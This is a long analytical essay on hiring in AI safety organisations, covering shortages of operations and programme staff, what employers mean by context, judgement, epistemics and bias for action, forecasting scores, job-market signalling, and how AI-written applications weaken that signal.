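Some people in the field regard government experience as a drawback. A public health specialist with more than 20 years' experience, mostly in federal, state and local government, recalled hearing from several people that former government employees were too rigid and rule-bound for AI safety. The specialist objected that public health workers constantly design responses to new problems without enough information or resources. The specialist heard these remarks in general conversations and about particular projects,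 never about a specific job, so they don't show that employers reject former officials. If employers share this view, they are probably overlooking useful people, because knowing the rules is a large part of implementing policy. Two other professionals with more than 25 years' experience, one in government and one in international policy, have described groups of colleagues considering a move into AI safety.

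Newcomers could once get this experience through the US government's Presidential Management Fellowship, which used a single national assessment to select graduates from any discipline and gave them two paid years in federal agencies. President Trump ended it in 2025. Within AI safety, roughly 15 to 20 fellowships prepare people for governance and policy work, and a few have left places unfilled despite plenty of applicants. If employers are right that much of the knowledge comes only from doing the job, the programmes that place fellows in government offices will be the most useful.

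## Operations and programme staff

A fellowship that places people in government offices needs someone to choose the fellows, arrange the placements and pay the stipends on time. Operations and programme staff do this work. Operations staff look after money, contracts, recruitment, offices and visas, while programme staff design and run fellowships, courses and conferences. In a small organisation, one person may do all of it.

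Senior staff have more discretion. A chief operating officer or head of operations helps decide how an organisation will hire, pay and manage people, then builds the systems to do it. A chief of staff takes over part of one leader's work. 80,000 Hours' *Scaling organisations making AI go well* (2026) describes one who ran an important hiring round and drafted the chief executive's public communications, so that the chief executive could work on more urgent strategic questions.

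The same review reports that employers in two surveys, one by 80,000 Hours and one by a grantmaker, had the most trouble filling senior management and operations posts. But Barnes's summary of what is probably the same 80,000 Hours survey lists chiefs of staff as only one of the four groups that were hardest to find.

### How a vacancy in operations holds back research

To hire a researcher, an organisation has to advertise the post, assess applicants, write a contract, perhaps sponsor a visa, set up payroll and train the recruit. If nobody runs operations, the founder does this work, and founders in AI safety are often researchers. *What new AI safety orgs get wrong about operations in year one* describes founders who struggle with these tasks at the expense of research only they can do. It was written by an operations specialist with 12 years' experience of early-stage nonprofits, who is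 new to AI safety and would like to do this kind of work in the field, but who says the same problems appear in every sector.

Suppose each employee creates two hours of operations work a week and the founder can spare 20 hours for it. With ten employees, the founder has no time left to recruit an eleventh, even if a funder has offered the money. A full-time head of operations could take over those 20 hours of work and spend another 20 on hiring, freeing the founder's 20 hours for research. With 20 employees, the head of operations would have no time left for hiring either. If a staff handbook and a good expenses system halved the work per employee, one person could support 40 employees.

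80,000 Hours' older review, *Operations management in high-impact organisations*, says operations becomes much more important as a team grows from five people to 30 or more. Many AI safety organisations are at about that stage, and some are growing fast. In 2026, 80,000 Hours knew of at least one nonprofit that planned to grow from about 40 staff to about 80 within a year.

An organisation without a head of operations can still hire a researcher or two by outsourcing payroll and asking senior staff to run the hiring round. The vacancy therefore limits growth more than it prevents hiring. Weronika Zurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) argues that a good head of operations might allow an organisation to hire several more researchers, but gives no example of an organisation that lost researchers because it lacked one.

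Founders can also hand over too much. One critic of the advice to "hire an ops person" found that team leads who called operations someone else's responsibility often had a serious failure they couldn't fix. Founders still need to know enough about operations to notice when something is going wrong.

### Which jobs outsiders can fill

People in the field divide this work into hard ops and soft ops. Hard ops is specialist support such as finance and law. An accountant can do their job well without knowing much about AI risk, so employers usually hire for these roles from outside the field. Soft ops includes programme management, talent work and general coordination, which involve deciding what is worth doing. For example, a programme manager who recruits mentors for a fellowship has to know which research directions look promising and which researchers supervise people well.

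Some routine-looking tasks also involve such decisions. The older 80,000 Hours review gives the example of how much legal risk to take when applying for visas. It found that hiring operations staff who weren't interested in effective altruism usually didn't work out, except in areas such as accounting and legal advice, partly because they were more likely to leave. But it relied on a 2017 survey and 12 practitioners, mostly from organisations close to that movement, and some of them thought this interest mattered less.

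How precisely an employer can define a job may matter more than whether it counts as hard or soft. Outsiders do best where the steps are clear, the job has a standard title and a manager can easily check the work. In its 2026 review, 80,000 Hours likewise says employers ask for less AI safety knowledge in well-defined jobs, such as building HR or IT systems. Recruiters need more, because they have to judge whether a candidate's views fit the organisation's mission.

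Some outsiders have nonetheless succeeded in jobs that involve recruitment. BlueDot Impact's *AI Safety Needs Generalists*, a panel for job-seekers, featured two of them. Joping Chai had worked in consulting, e-commerce and Singapore's public service before joining Apollo Research as people and operations manager. Yordanos Asmare leads people operations at FAR.AI after more than a decade in venture capital, start-ups and NGOs. BlueDot chose them because they had managed to enter the field, so their examples show that outsiders can get these jobs but not how often they do.

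Small organisations can't always separate the two kinds of work. Forethought, a research organisation with 15 staff, advertised an *Operations Associate / Manager* post that combines finance, HR, office management, IT, compliance and events. It pays £75,000 to £100,000 and welcomes people who are new to operations in AI safety, provided they are excited about Forethought's mission. Forethought can take a newcomer partly because an experienced manager will train them. A larger organisation could hire a finance specialist whose job doesn't require thinking about AI.

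### What zero to five applicants means

The most striking evidence of a shortage is still Kairos and Constellation's figure of zero to five qualified applicants for many non-research posts. According to a footnote in *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers. It's Generalists*, these were mainly posts that required more knowledge of AI safety than a BlueDot course provides. Few applicants from outside the field would have that knowledge, however good they were at operations. The figure therefore describes soft ops and doesn't show that organisations struggle to hire accountants.

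The claim of a shortage also depends on employers' judgement of who was qualified. Kairos and Constellation didn't publish a list of hiring rounds or say how employers had assessed the applicants. Launching their Generator Residency also gave them a reason to emphasise the shortage. But they know these jobs well, and they presumably started the programme because they believed the shortage was real.

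One explanation for the shortage of operations and programme staff is a lack of training and entry-level jobs. By one estimate, a few hundred people do non-research work in the field, compared with a few thousand researchers. Fewer people now aim for these jobs because research programmes have grown, some other routes into the field have closed, and many people worry that AI will advance too quickly for a slow career change to be worthwhile. Employers don't want to give important operations work to untested juniors, who then have nowhere to prove themselves.

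Lack of interest is another cause. One expert told 80,000 Hours that good programme managers were much harder to find than researchers because fewer people wanted the job. Operations staff get little recognition because colleagues take their work for granted until something goes wrong. The older review argued that employers should pay more to make up for this, although some university institutes couldn't because their universities set salaries. Organisations that could pay more but haven't tried it can't be sure that there are no suitable people.

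### Eight conversations about generalists

Another study from spring 2026 asked employers whether they were short of generalists and why. The two researchers who ran it, and who later conducted the interviews for *New talent is coming to AI safety*, contacted about 20 organisations. They completed seven interviews, including two with the same person, and received one written reply. Most participants worked in field-building or governance and held senior posts in operations, finance or hiring. The researchers used AI to do an initial sort of the answers into themes, then checked all of it by hand.

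They made six observations:

- Outsiders have no reliable way into these jobs except a personal connection.
- Some organisations feel the shortage badly and others hardly notice it.
- The field lacks people who know how businesses, governments and other outside institutions work.
- Organisations tend to hire from within the field, even for jobs that need other experience.
- Employers disagree about whether to look first for commitment to the mission or for professional skill.
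- Organisations may lack procedures and records as well as people.

The sample is far too small to show how common any of these problems is, and it includes few technical organisations. Both researchers were also looking for AI safety jobs at their own expense. They started with the idea that the field needed fellowships for specific kinds of operations work and planned to create something to fill the gap. They acknowledged all this and asked readers for contrary evidence.

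One participant, who leads a small, established research organisation, said that finding operations staff was not among its main challenges, and that it had solved its latest difficulty by hiring someone through a referral. This suggests that a well-connected employer can avoid trouble hiring operations staff, and that some other employers may be searching badly. There could still be a wider shortage, since the recruit may have left a vacancy at another AI safety organisation.

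A participant who matches candidates with employers said that about half the roles they handled in a year were close to operations. This is good evidence of demand for operations staff, but not of scarcity, because those roles could have been easy to fill.

### How long it takes to learn the context

The main disagreement is whether an experienced outsider can learn enough about AI safety on the job. Several participants thought a competent senior professional could learn enough in weeks for most generalist roles, whereas professional judgement and outside contacts take years to build. One organisation hired someone with no AI safety experience to work with outside institutions. The recruit picked up the context in weeks and made the organisation much more efficient.

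BlueDot Impact heard something similar from its hiring managers, who didn't require years of AI safety experience. It identified lack of context as the biggest barrier for capable newcomers and recommended its own free 30-hour course, but the posts that Kairos and Constellation described required more than that. The two accounts are compatible if they concern different jobs.

A commenter who had run a small AI safety group in Australia and New Zealand doubted that anyone could learn the context in weeks without a lot of individual mentoring, and suspected that people who claimed otherwise had low standards. Newcomers may be able to list the field's main schools of thought without understanding how differently their members see the world. The commenter had made this mistake too, and admitted having little management experience. An organiser of educational programmes also reported struggling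 with recruits from outside the field because context mattered so much.

Mentoring is scarce, but some employers provide it. 80,000 Hours notes that field-building organisations have little management capacity, so newcomers may get less guidance than in research. It also says in its 2026 review that some organisations now run reading groups for recruits, send them to conferences and give them staff mentors. Nobody has published results on how much faster these recruits learn.

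Employers and candidates may also mean different things by "context". An outsider can learn in a few weeks what the main organisations do, which risks worry them and what their jargon means. Forming a view of what the field should do next takes longer, and only some jobs require one.

| Post | A decision that depends on context | When a mistake would show |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll specialist | Hardly any | By the next payday |
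| Events manager | Whom to invite to a research workshop | At the event or soon after |
| Fellowship manager | Which applicants to admit | After a year or more |
| Chief operating officer | How to budget if AI may transform the field within three years | After several years, if ever |

A new payroll specialist can safely learn from small mistakes. A chief operating officer who signs a ten-year office lease may not find out for years whether it was a mistake, though colleagues who expect rapid change in AI would have objected at once. Slow feedback also makes the dispute hard to settle. An employer pleased with an outsider's efficiency may overlook poor strategic choices, while a sceptic may mistake a difference of opinion for a lack of context.

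A person who had hired for senior operations posts at a research organisation said that outsiders often get decisions wrong, such as whether to recruit junior or senior researchers, who the audience for the research is, and whether to encourage people to work at weekends. A manager from another industry will have sensible views on all three, but those views may depend on assumptions that don't hold in AI safety. This employer valued such advice but wanted to be free to overrule it.

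### Hiring for the next job

Employers ask for more context than the advertised job requires because the person they hire may be promoted. The Australasian commenter saw two options. An organisation can hire someone with little understanding of strategy and limit how far they can rise, which may work for an accountant who is happy to remain one. Otherwise it needs someone who has a reasonable grasp of strategy and shares the organisation's values. The commenter added that even hiring the accountant carries a risk for the field, because another organisation may later hire them for a job that doesn't suit them.

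Small organisations have good reason to look for leadership potential when they hire. A head of operations in a team of 15 may be the obvious person to stand in for the chief executive, and in a growing organisation a junior recruit can be running a department within a few years. But an employer that requires every recruit to be a potential leader will reject people who could do the current job.

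Limiting an outsider's role can drive away the best candidates. An anonymous manager with roughly nine years' experience was approached by several effective altruism organisations about senior operations posts but didn't apply for many of them. Some advertisements devoted more than half the job to routine processes, or read like a list of tasks the leaders disliked. One hiring manager more or less told the candidate that they would have no part in the biggest strategic decisions because they weren't technical.

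The person who had hired for such posts thought the manager was exaggerating the problem, and complained that some candidates refuse to do any routine work. They had done repetitive but important work themselves, personally speaking to about 60 applicants for a training course. Both complaints can be fair. A good head of operations has to do some dull work, but few experienced managers will accept a job that is mostly dull work and gives them no say in strategy.

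### Committed juniors or experienced outsiders

Zurek says employers choose between juniors who share the mission and senior people who don't. This is partly hearsay, as Zurek had been in the field for four months and had interviewed five senior operations professionals. Participants in the eight conversations similarly described plenty of motivated juniors and few experienced managers.

The better choice depends on which candidate can learn what they lack sooner. If an outsider needs three months to learn the context and a junior needs three years to learn management, the outsider is the better choice for an urgent senior vacancy. If the outsider also needs years, or never comes to share the organisation's priorities, the junior looks much better, particularly since the employer has already seen them work.

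According to 80,000 Hours, many employers have concentrated on training and promoting early-career staff because they struggle to find experienced people who understand their thinking. One expert would accept a candidate with several fewer years of management experience if that person could stand in for the organisation's leaders on strategy. But employers may prefer juniors simply because they know them.

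Promoting from within also has drawbacks. One participant in the eight conversations had seen staff without an operations background make operations decisions as researchers would, and colleagues had to correct the results. The participant with the most hiring experience thought the best sign of a good operations recruit was nonprofit experience, which teaches people to deal with compliance rules and funding cycles. A former charity finance director might therefore be a better hire than a recent fellow or a corporate manager. *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports, however, that one employer's applicants with impressive operations CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials.

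Employers may also be looking in too few places. Zurek wrote that almost no pools of candidates outside AI safety had field-building experience. Commenters found this astonishing, since the environmental, labour and health movements have employed organisers for decades. Zurek replied that such people exist but are hard to find because they have no shared professional community and rarely have "field-building" in their job titles. A good recruiter could solve this problem. The recruits would already know how to build a movement, though they would still have to learn about AI safety.

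### Missing records

Some of the trouble may come from organisations that write too little down. One participant in the eight conversations had worked at a six-year-old organisation with no record of how it had made decisions, and had to piece together its history by asking a chain of former staff. They thought the field lacked written procedures, handover processes and ways of measuring progress. Several others described similar problems without using those terms.

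When an organisation doesn't record the reasons for its decisions, each departure creates a shortage. A new head of operations may spend months finding out why the organisation chose its pay scale or what it promised funders, and that knowledge will be lost again when they leave. Recruits also take longer to become useful. Some of the context that employers want may be their own undocumented history, which even someone with years in AI safety would have to learn.

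It isn't clear whether the shortage of staff or the lack of written records came first. Small teams don't write procedures because nobody has time, and then spend more time answering the same questions. An outside specialist on a short contract could set up much of what new organisations lack, such as accounts, data-protection policies and a schedule of board meetings. But only the people who made past decisions can explain them, so organisations need to get those explanations in writing before those people leave.

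## What employers mean by context, judgement, epistemics and bias for action

It's harder for an organisation to write down what it wants from its next recruit than how it made its past decisions. Applicants mostly have to work out from job advertisements what employers mean by context, judgement, epistemics and a bias for action.

### Two accounts of what employers look for

Few AI safety employers have explained what set their stronger applicants apart. Coefficient Giving did so in the rejection letter from its spring 2026 hiring round, which appeared in the comments on Muehlhauser's post about the shortage of grantmakers. The letter gave no individual feedback, but it described three things that had helped people stand out:

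- They had already spent meaningful time on AI safety, biosecurity or a related field, and could give a specific reason why the work matters.
- They proposed projects that were plausibly important, neglected by others and possible to make progress on.
- They did well on a short assignment that tested calibrated reasoning, thinking in terms of expected value, and clear, dense writing.

When a calibrated person says they are 80% sure, they are right about 80% of the time. Expected value is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability.

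The letter went to people who hadn't advanced, so it explains how applicants got through the early stages but not how Coefficient Giving chose between finalists. In its advertisement for the same jobs, Coefficient Giving also asked for ownership, speed and skill at building relationships, none of which appeared in the letter. A short written exercise reveals little about these, so Coefficient Giving may have assessed them later.

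The other account comes from BlueDot Impact, which interviewed more than ten hiring managers in technical research, policy and communications. The managers wanted independent, committed people, whom BlueDot described in composite profiles. The engineer can build a working system from vague requirements, and the policy lead has worked directly with government and knows how to get a memo to the right person. BlueDot doesn't report how many managers asked for each trait.

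The managers wanted applicants to explain in their own words why the work matters, and ideally to have made career choices that reflect that. Part of the reason is that these organisations have fewer than 50 staff and can't match the salaries of large technology companies.

Coefficient Giving's letter puts more weight on reasoning, and BlueDot's managers put more on a record of finished work. This is probably because the jobs differ, since a grantmaker mainly writes recommendations while an engineer builds systems that either work or don't.

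### Context

Context means knowledge of AI risk and the field, and it helps people assess proposals. Suppose an applicant to a fellowship proposes a new test of whether AI models deceive their users. A programme manager who remembers that another group tried the same test last year without success can ask what the applicant would do differently. Without that knowledge, the manager might accept the project because it sounds original, and the fellow could spend two months running into the same problems.

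Employers differ widely in how much context they require. For its *Program Officer, AI Model Safety* role, the OpenAI Foundation (the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI) asks for at least three years' experience in AI safety and for the applicant's own views on how AI will develop. Coefficient Giving wanted grantmakers to be familiar with the organisations and people working on catastrophic risks, but said they didn't need to be able to replicate a technical paper. For Constellation's *Talent Mobilization Program Manager* role, familiarity with the field is only a bonus.

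That is surprising, because Constellation co-wrote *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap*, which treats context as a core requirement for many non-research jobs. It argues that generalists need context to spot valuable opportunities that others would miss. Constellation's programme manager, though, runs application rounds within a framework set by a team lead, and an employer can accept less context from someone who doesn't have to decide what is worth doing.

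### Mission alignment

Mission alignment, or caring about reducing AI risk, is separate from context, which means knowing the field. A nurse who started worrying about AI last month may care a great deal and know almost nothing about the field, but can learn about it by reading. Reading wouldn't give mission alignment to a lobbyist who already knows the field thoroughly and fights safety rules.

At work, alignment shows most clearly when it conflicts with self-interest. A programme manager who has it will recommend closing their own course if the graduates don't go on to useful work, even if they could use its high attendance to argue for another year's funding.

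Employers often group context with motivation. METR's *Director of Operations* (2025) lists a deep understanding of METR's work and excitement about it under "Mission Alignment". Coefficient Giving's letter also combined engagement with the field and motivation in a single item. BlueDot recommends its course as a source of context and adds that employers see it as a strong signal of motivation.

This is partly reasonable, because people who care about a subject tend to read about it, but knowledge is poor evidence of commitment in someone new to the field. The two researchers behind the eight conversations about generalists suspected that hiring managers were mistaking a lack of context for a lack of commitment. A sincere newcomer may not yet know the expected vocabulary, and people can learn it without being committed.

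Some employers in those conversations put commitment first because they could teach context later. Others looked mainly for professional skill, reasoning that anyone willing to accept the field's low pay and uncertain career prospects had already shown commitment. That reasoning doesn't hold for every job, since the OpenAI Foundation's post pays $220,000 to $300,000, which could attract people who care little about AI risk.

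One field-building employer said it rejected some applicants because they wanted to work on AI ethics rather than catastrophic risk, and others because they knew too little about AI safety. Applicants who knew too little could study and apply again, but those who preferred AI ethics would have had to change their goals.

### Epistemics

Epistemics refers to habits of forming beliefs well, which show in how someone handles a convenient result. Suppose an AI model fails every task in a test of whether it could help with a cyberattack. A researcher with good epistemics checks the logs before concluding that the model is safe, even if everyone expected it to be. If she finds that a broken tool caused half the failures, she reports that the test is inconclusive, even if the results are due that day.

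Coefficient Giving asked grantmakers for "good reasoning transparency", which means showing the evidence and assumptions behind a conclusion so that a reader can check it. For research posts, it has also asked for "good epistemic judgment" and comfort with rough calculations based on sparse data. The OpenAI Foundation wants its grantmaker to explain their reasoning, and point out risks and uncertainties, in writing. METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Research* describes strong candidates as people who reliably notice subtle but important flaws in a method.

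Candidates can state their uncertainty and still take a position. In an advertisement for a biosecurity job, BlueDot Impact asked for strong opinions, loosely held. The applicant should be able to name three to five specific obstacles to better biological defences, argue which matter most, and revise that view as evidence comes in. Saying that the subject needs more research would not be enough, because it gives colleagues no view to test or correct.

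### Bias for action

A bias for action shows when a problem comes up that nobody has been told to fix. Suppose a programme manager learns on Friday afternoon that a fellow arriving on Sunday has nowhere to stay. A manager with a bias for action books a room within the budget and tells the team afterwards, rather than adding the problem to the agenda for Tuesday's meeting.

BlueDot Impact's *Head of Operations* asked for someone whose instinct is to fix a problem immediately, "not write a document and schedule a meeting". Coefficient Giving asked for people who take full responsibility for poorly defined projects, even when this involves unusual or time-consuming work. METR wants researchers who work fast and aren't put off by a task that nobody has done before.

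Acting quickly is dangerous when a mistake is hard to undo. If a researcher publishes a flaw in an AI company's security before the company has fixed it, criminals can use it, and the researcher can't take the information back. Constellation therefore wants its programme manager to work independently from day to day but to seek advice on high-stakes decisions. METR expects research managers to know when to insist on rigour and when to release the work. These employers want speed, but an applicant who doesn't also show that they know when to slow down may worry them.

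### The parts of judgement

80,000 Hours' *Notes on good judgement and how to develop it* defines judgement as "the ability to weigh complex information and reach calibrated conclusions". This is close to what others in the field call epistemics. Employers usually mean something broader that includes deciding what to do, such as which questions to work on, and someone who weighs evidence carefully can still choose questions that don't matter.

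*Collection of definitions of “good judgement”* summarises a 2019 account by Buck Shlegeris that comes closer to this broader meaning. In his account, good judgement includes spotting the important questions, making quick guesses at the answers, noticing when evidence is misleading, and knowing which plans are likely to work. It also includes knowing when you are out of your depth and whom to trust.

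We can divide judgement into five parts. Suppose a grantmaker has three weeks to decide on a $1 million proposal for a public database of dangerous things that AI models can do.

| Part of judgement | A good decision | A poor decision |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing what matters | Find out first whether any company or government would use the database | Spend two weeks correcting the budget |
| Estimating under uncertainty | Learn that three of ten similar databases lasted two years, start from 30% and adjust for this team | Call success "likely" because the proposal is well written |
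| Assessing people | Ask former colleagues why the founder's staff keep leaving | Treat the founder's publications as proof that they can manage people |
| Foreseeing harm | Notice that detailed entries could help criminals, and require restricted access | Consider only the benefits |
| Knowing when to defer | Follow a security expert's advice on access, but not on the founder's management skills | Follow a famous researcher's advice on everything |

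Employers stress different qualities. The OpenAI Foundation wants someone who ranks opportunities by impact, tractability and neglectedness and acts on the ranking. Constellation asks for "strong interpersonal judgment", because its programme manager builds trust with fellows and helps place them in jobs. METR wants research managers who can tell what makes a researcher excellent, and a director of operations who knows when to rely on other people's expertise. Coefficient Giving asked for candidates who focus on the most important considerations and have sensible views of people and organisations.

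Foreseeing harm is less prominent in these advertisements, although Coefficient Giving mentions good instincts about due diligence. A writer on senior hiring in the field gave foreseeing harm more weight, and included understanding the likely consequences of one's actions and being able to imagine how a plan could fail.

Knowing when to defer is hard because advisers disagree. In *Good judgement and its components*, Owen Cotton-Barratt imagines someone whose useful sources of advice include a spreadsheet, a partner and a professional marketer. Cotton-Barratt thinks judgement usually consists of choosing how much weight to give each source, and that people nearly always do this by rule of thumb. 80,000 Hours adds that even someone who never makes the big decisions needs enough judgement to choose whom to listen to.

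### Why these employers prize judgement

Most employers value good decisions. When 80,000 Hours analysed US labour data for the skills that make people most employable, judgement and decision-making ranked first, though the analysis defined the skill more broadly than 80,000 Hours itself does. AI safety employers have additional reasons to want good judgement.

One reason employers want good judgement is that the senior staff who told MATS they could take on few juniors also have little time to check each junior's decisions. They therefore prefer people whose work needs less checking.

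Founders and other staff also get weak feedback. 80,000 Hours points out that an existential catastrophe can happen only once, so nobody can collect much data on what prevents one. AI safety is too new to have many tested rules for newcomers to follow, whereas engineers can rely on established formulas.

Mistakes can be expensive as well. A poor grant can waste millions of dollars and occupy a team that could have done something better.

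Effective altruism leaders' stated preferences in a 2020 survey fit this explanation. The leaders rated the traits they most wanted in new members over the next five years. Good judgement scored 5.8, ahead of analytical intelligence (5.1), entrepreneurial mindset (5.0), independent thinking (5.0) and ambition (3.3). The survey covered the whole movement rather than jobs in AI safety, and it is now six years old.

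### Whether judgement is one ability

If feedback is weak, how could anyone in AI safety have developed good judgement? Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein addressed the general problem in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Kahneman had spent decades studying errors in intuition, while Klein had studied experts, such as firefighters, whose intuitions were often right. They agreed that for experience to produce reliable intuition, the environment must be regular enough for the available cues to predict what happens, and the person must have had long practice with good feedback.

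Firefighters largely meet both conditions, because fires behave in fairly regular ways and firefighters soon find out when they guess wrong. People who pick individual shares or make long-range political forecasts generally don't. Kahneman and Klein also warned that confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is reliable, since people can feel equally sure whether or not the conditions hold. A professional's intuitions can be reliable for one part of a job and unreliable for another.

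Grantmakers get feedback on some of their judgements but not others. After several years, they will have seen many founders succeed or fail at hiring a team, so their hunches about a new founder may be somewhat reliable. But they will have had no feedback on which grants prevented a catastrophe, so an employer who trusts their hunches about founders has no good reason to place equal trust in their hunches about which risk matters most.

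This suggests that judgement is several abilities, but some traits seem to help with all of them. According to 80,000 Hours, good forecasters tend to be open-minded, comfortable with numbers, reflective and willing to update their views. It also cites the psychologist Keith Stanovich's work on rationality, roughly the ability to avoid common biases, which correlates with intelligence at about 0.7. About half the variation in one therefore goes with variation in the other (0.7² = 0.49), so very intelligent people can still often be wrong.

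Skill at estimating under uncertainty probably carries over fairly well between subjects, while assessing people and foreseeing harm probably depend more on experience of the particular work. An employer could therefore learn something from a candidate's record in another field, but should look at what decisions the candidate made there.

### What a forecasting score measures

Researchers have measured forecasting better than any other part of judgement. The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran tournaments in which people estimated the probabilities of events in current affairs, and he scored their estimates against what happened. The tournaments identified the most accurate forecasters and their habits. Tetlock's team used the results to build a training programme, which they tested in a randomised trial. 80,000 Hours reports that the training improved accuracy by around 10% and the effect lasted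 for several years.

The Brier score is a common measure of forecasting accuracy. It is the average squared difference between the probability given to each event and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. Always answering 50% gives 0.25.

Suppose Ana and Ben each forecast whether four fellows will finish their projects on time.

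| Fellow | Finished on time | Ana's forecast | Ben's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellow 1 | Yes | 90% | 75% |
| Fellow 2 | Yes | 80% | 75% |
| Fellow 3 | No | 30% | 75% |
| Fellow 4 | Yes | 70% | 75% |

Ana's score is (0.1² + 0.2² + 0.3² + 0.3²) / 4, or about 0.058. Ben's is (0.25² + 0.25² + 0.75² + 0.25²) / 4, or about 0.188. Ben is perfectly calibrated, because he said 75% each time and three of the four fellows finished. But nobody could use his forecasts to work out which fellow needs help, as they could with Ana's. An employer would need far more than four forecasts to rule out luck.

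The score also doesn't measure what people do with their forecasts. Suppose Ana sees that the third fellow is struggling and spends a week helping them finish. Her 30% forecast is now badly wrong, so her score worsens to about 0.158. Ben's improves to about 0.063, although he noticed nothing. He now looks like the better forecaster, even though Ana is plainly the better programme manager.

A Brier score also doesn't reflect the stakes. A wrong forecast about a late report counts as much as an equally wrong one about a leak of dangerous information. Someone else usually chooses the questions, so a good score doesn't show that a person would have asked the right ones. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that forecasting and judgement differ, but thinks they overlap enough that getting better at one probably improves the other. A contributor to an online discussion guessed that forecasting was about 1%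 of good judgement, which seems much too low for a grantmaker who estimates chances of success every week.

One commenter on Muehlhauser's post suggested recruiting top forecasters as grantmakers. They would probably be good at estimating whether a project will work. Their forecasting scores wouldn't show whether they could think of an organisation the field lacks or persuade someone to found it, which is much of what Coefficient Giving wants its new grantmakers to do.

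### "Fit" and cultural similarity

Some critics suspect that employers use vague terms to prefer people like themselves, and research "taste" invites the same suspicion. Muehlhauser explained that Coefficient Giving doesn't always make an offer to the runner-up because it has a high bar for overall "fit for the role". A commenter asked what that meant, and said people often use such terms to justify arbitrary, though not necessarily illegal, discrimination. Another argued that an organisation isn't really short of talent if it leaves a supposedly critical post empty for lack of "fit".

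The field's habits partly support the critics. In its letter, Coefficient Giving praised writing that reflected "the analytical style central to grant investigation work". Someone who has spent years in effective altruism will naturally write about expected value and neglectedness. An equally careful reasoner from law or public health may present the same argument as a list of precedents or a plan with safeguards, and an assessor may wrongly conclude that they reason less well. This may also be why some people in the field consider former officials too "rule-bound". A commenter on *New talent is coming to AI safety* thought that staff who run hiring rounds alongside their main jobs often lack the expertise to recognise a good candidate.

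Employers reply that they have practical reasons for a high bar. Muehlhauser said there were several, but named only the shortage of managers' time. Certain habits also matter for the work itself. If a grantmaker writes that a project has a 40% chance of success and explains why, a colleague can challenge that number much more easily than the word "promising". METR describes "Culture Fit" as the ability to keep its "scrappy-but-professional" culture while adding necessary structure, which is a real skill in someone who has to introduce expense rules to a team of researchers.

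The reply works when an employer can name the behaviour and say why the job needs it. It doesn't justify rejecting someone for a lack of "fit" that nobody can explain. Employers could guard against this by accepting descriptions of the behaviour in any vocabulary. A health official who writes "we will stop the programme if fewer than a third of clinics have joined by June" has stated a clear test for changing course without the field's jargon.

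## Why good candidates cannot easily prove these qualities

An employer who accepts good reasoning in any vocabulary still has to work out whether an applicant reasons well. Anyone can claim good judgement in a cover letter, so the claim alone is not evidence of it. The economist Michael Spence explained in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) what else an applicant must do to make such a claim credible.

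### When an application separates strong candidates from weak ones

Spence compared hiring to buying a lottery ticket, because an employer pays for a recruit before learning how productive they are. Beforehand, the employer can see only things like education and work history. Spence called the ones that applicants can change "signals", and changing them usually takes money, time or effort. A signal separates strong candidates from weak ones only if the strong ones can spend less to acquire it. Otherwise everyone will invest in it equally.

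In Spence's example, workers in one group are each worth 1 to an employer, and workers in another are each worth 2. Each unit of education costs the first group 1 and the second group ½. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units and 1 to everyone else. The less productive workers would have to spend 1.5 to gain 1, so they don't get the education, but the more productive workers do because they spend only 0.75 for the same gain. Any threshold between 1 and 2 units has the same effect. Education makes nobody more productive in this example, but the employer can still use it to tell the two groups apart.

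A written application can work the same way. Suppose an employer asks for a plan for a new fellowship, and any candidate would spend up to 12 hours to reach the next round. A strong candidate can write a convincing plan in five hours, while a weak one needs 20 hours of reading and redrafting. Language models then reduce the time everyone needs.

| | Strong candidate | Weak candidate |
|---|---|---|
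| No AI | Spends 5 hours, gains 7 | Would spend 20 hours, lose 8 |
| AI halves the time | Spends 2.5 hours, gains 9.5 | Spends 10 hours, gains 2 |
| AI writes nearly all of it | Spends 1 hour, gains 11 | Spends 1 hour, gains 11 |

Suppose 50 of 500 potential applicants are strong. Without AI, the employer receives 50 convincing plans, all from strong candidates. In both of the other cases, it receives 500 convincing plans, and one in ten comes from a strong candidate.

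When AI halves the time, the employer can restore the signal by asking for a plan twice as long, which brings the times back to five and 20 hours. That doesn't work when AI does nearly everything, because a longer plan takes everyone the same small amount of extra time. The employer would need a different task, one on which strong candidates still save time by knowing what matters.

A nonprofit that hires two people a year could take many years to notice that good applications no longer predict good work. Spence assumed that employers revise their beliefs about each signal as they see how their recruits turn out, but an employer this small has few recruits to learn from.

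### What happened when AI began writing applications

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied this change on Freelancer.com, a website where employers hire people for one-off jobs. Their data cover 2.7 million applications to about 61,000 coding jobs, which had budgets of $30 to $250 and were posted between January 2021 and July 2024. Each application had a price and a short written proposal. Galdin and Silbert used a language model to score each proposal, mainly on how well it was tailored to the job. Proposals that workers had copied almost word for word from their earlier ones got no credit for tailoring.

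Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances of getting the job as much as lowering the price by about $26. Employers had good reason to value these proposals, because workers spent longer on them, and workers who put in more effort were more likely to complete the job successfully.

By spring 2024, the same improvement was worth only about $15, and a high score no longer predicted that a worker would complete the job. Among proposals written with the website's own AI tool, those that took the least time tended to score highest. Employers also had more to read, since the average job drew 63 applications, up from 29.

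Galdin and Silbert then simulated a market in which proposals reveal nothing. The most able fifth of workers won jobs 19% less often than before, and the least able fifth won them 14% more often. Workers' profiles couldn't replace the lost information, because reputation and other visible characteristics explained only about 3% of the variation in ability. Employers were still slightly better off in the simulation, because workers competed harder on price and average wages fell by 5%. AI safety employers usually advertise a salary range, so lower wages wouldn't compensate them for weaker recruits in the same way.

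The typical proposal on Freelancer.com took less than two minutes to write, so it is only a rough guide to applications that take hours. *Labor market signals* (2026) offers a closer comparison in two field experiments on cover letters. Language models improved the letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not lead to more interviews. The improvements were mostly in standard passages that matter less to recruiters. When recruiters learned that applicants were using AI, they placed more value on excellent letters written by people. A distinctive letter may therefore still help, as long as the recruiter believes the applicant wrote it.

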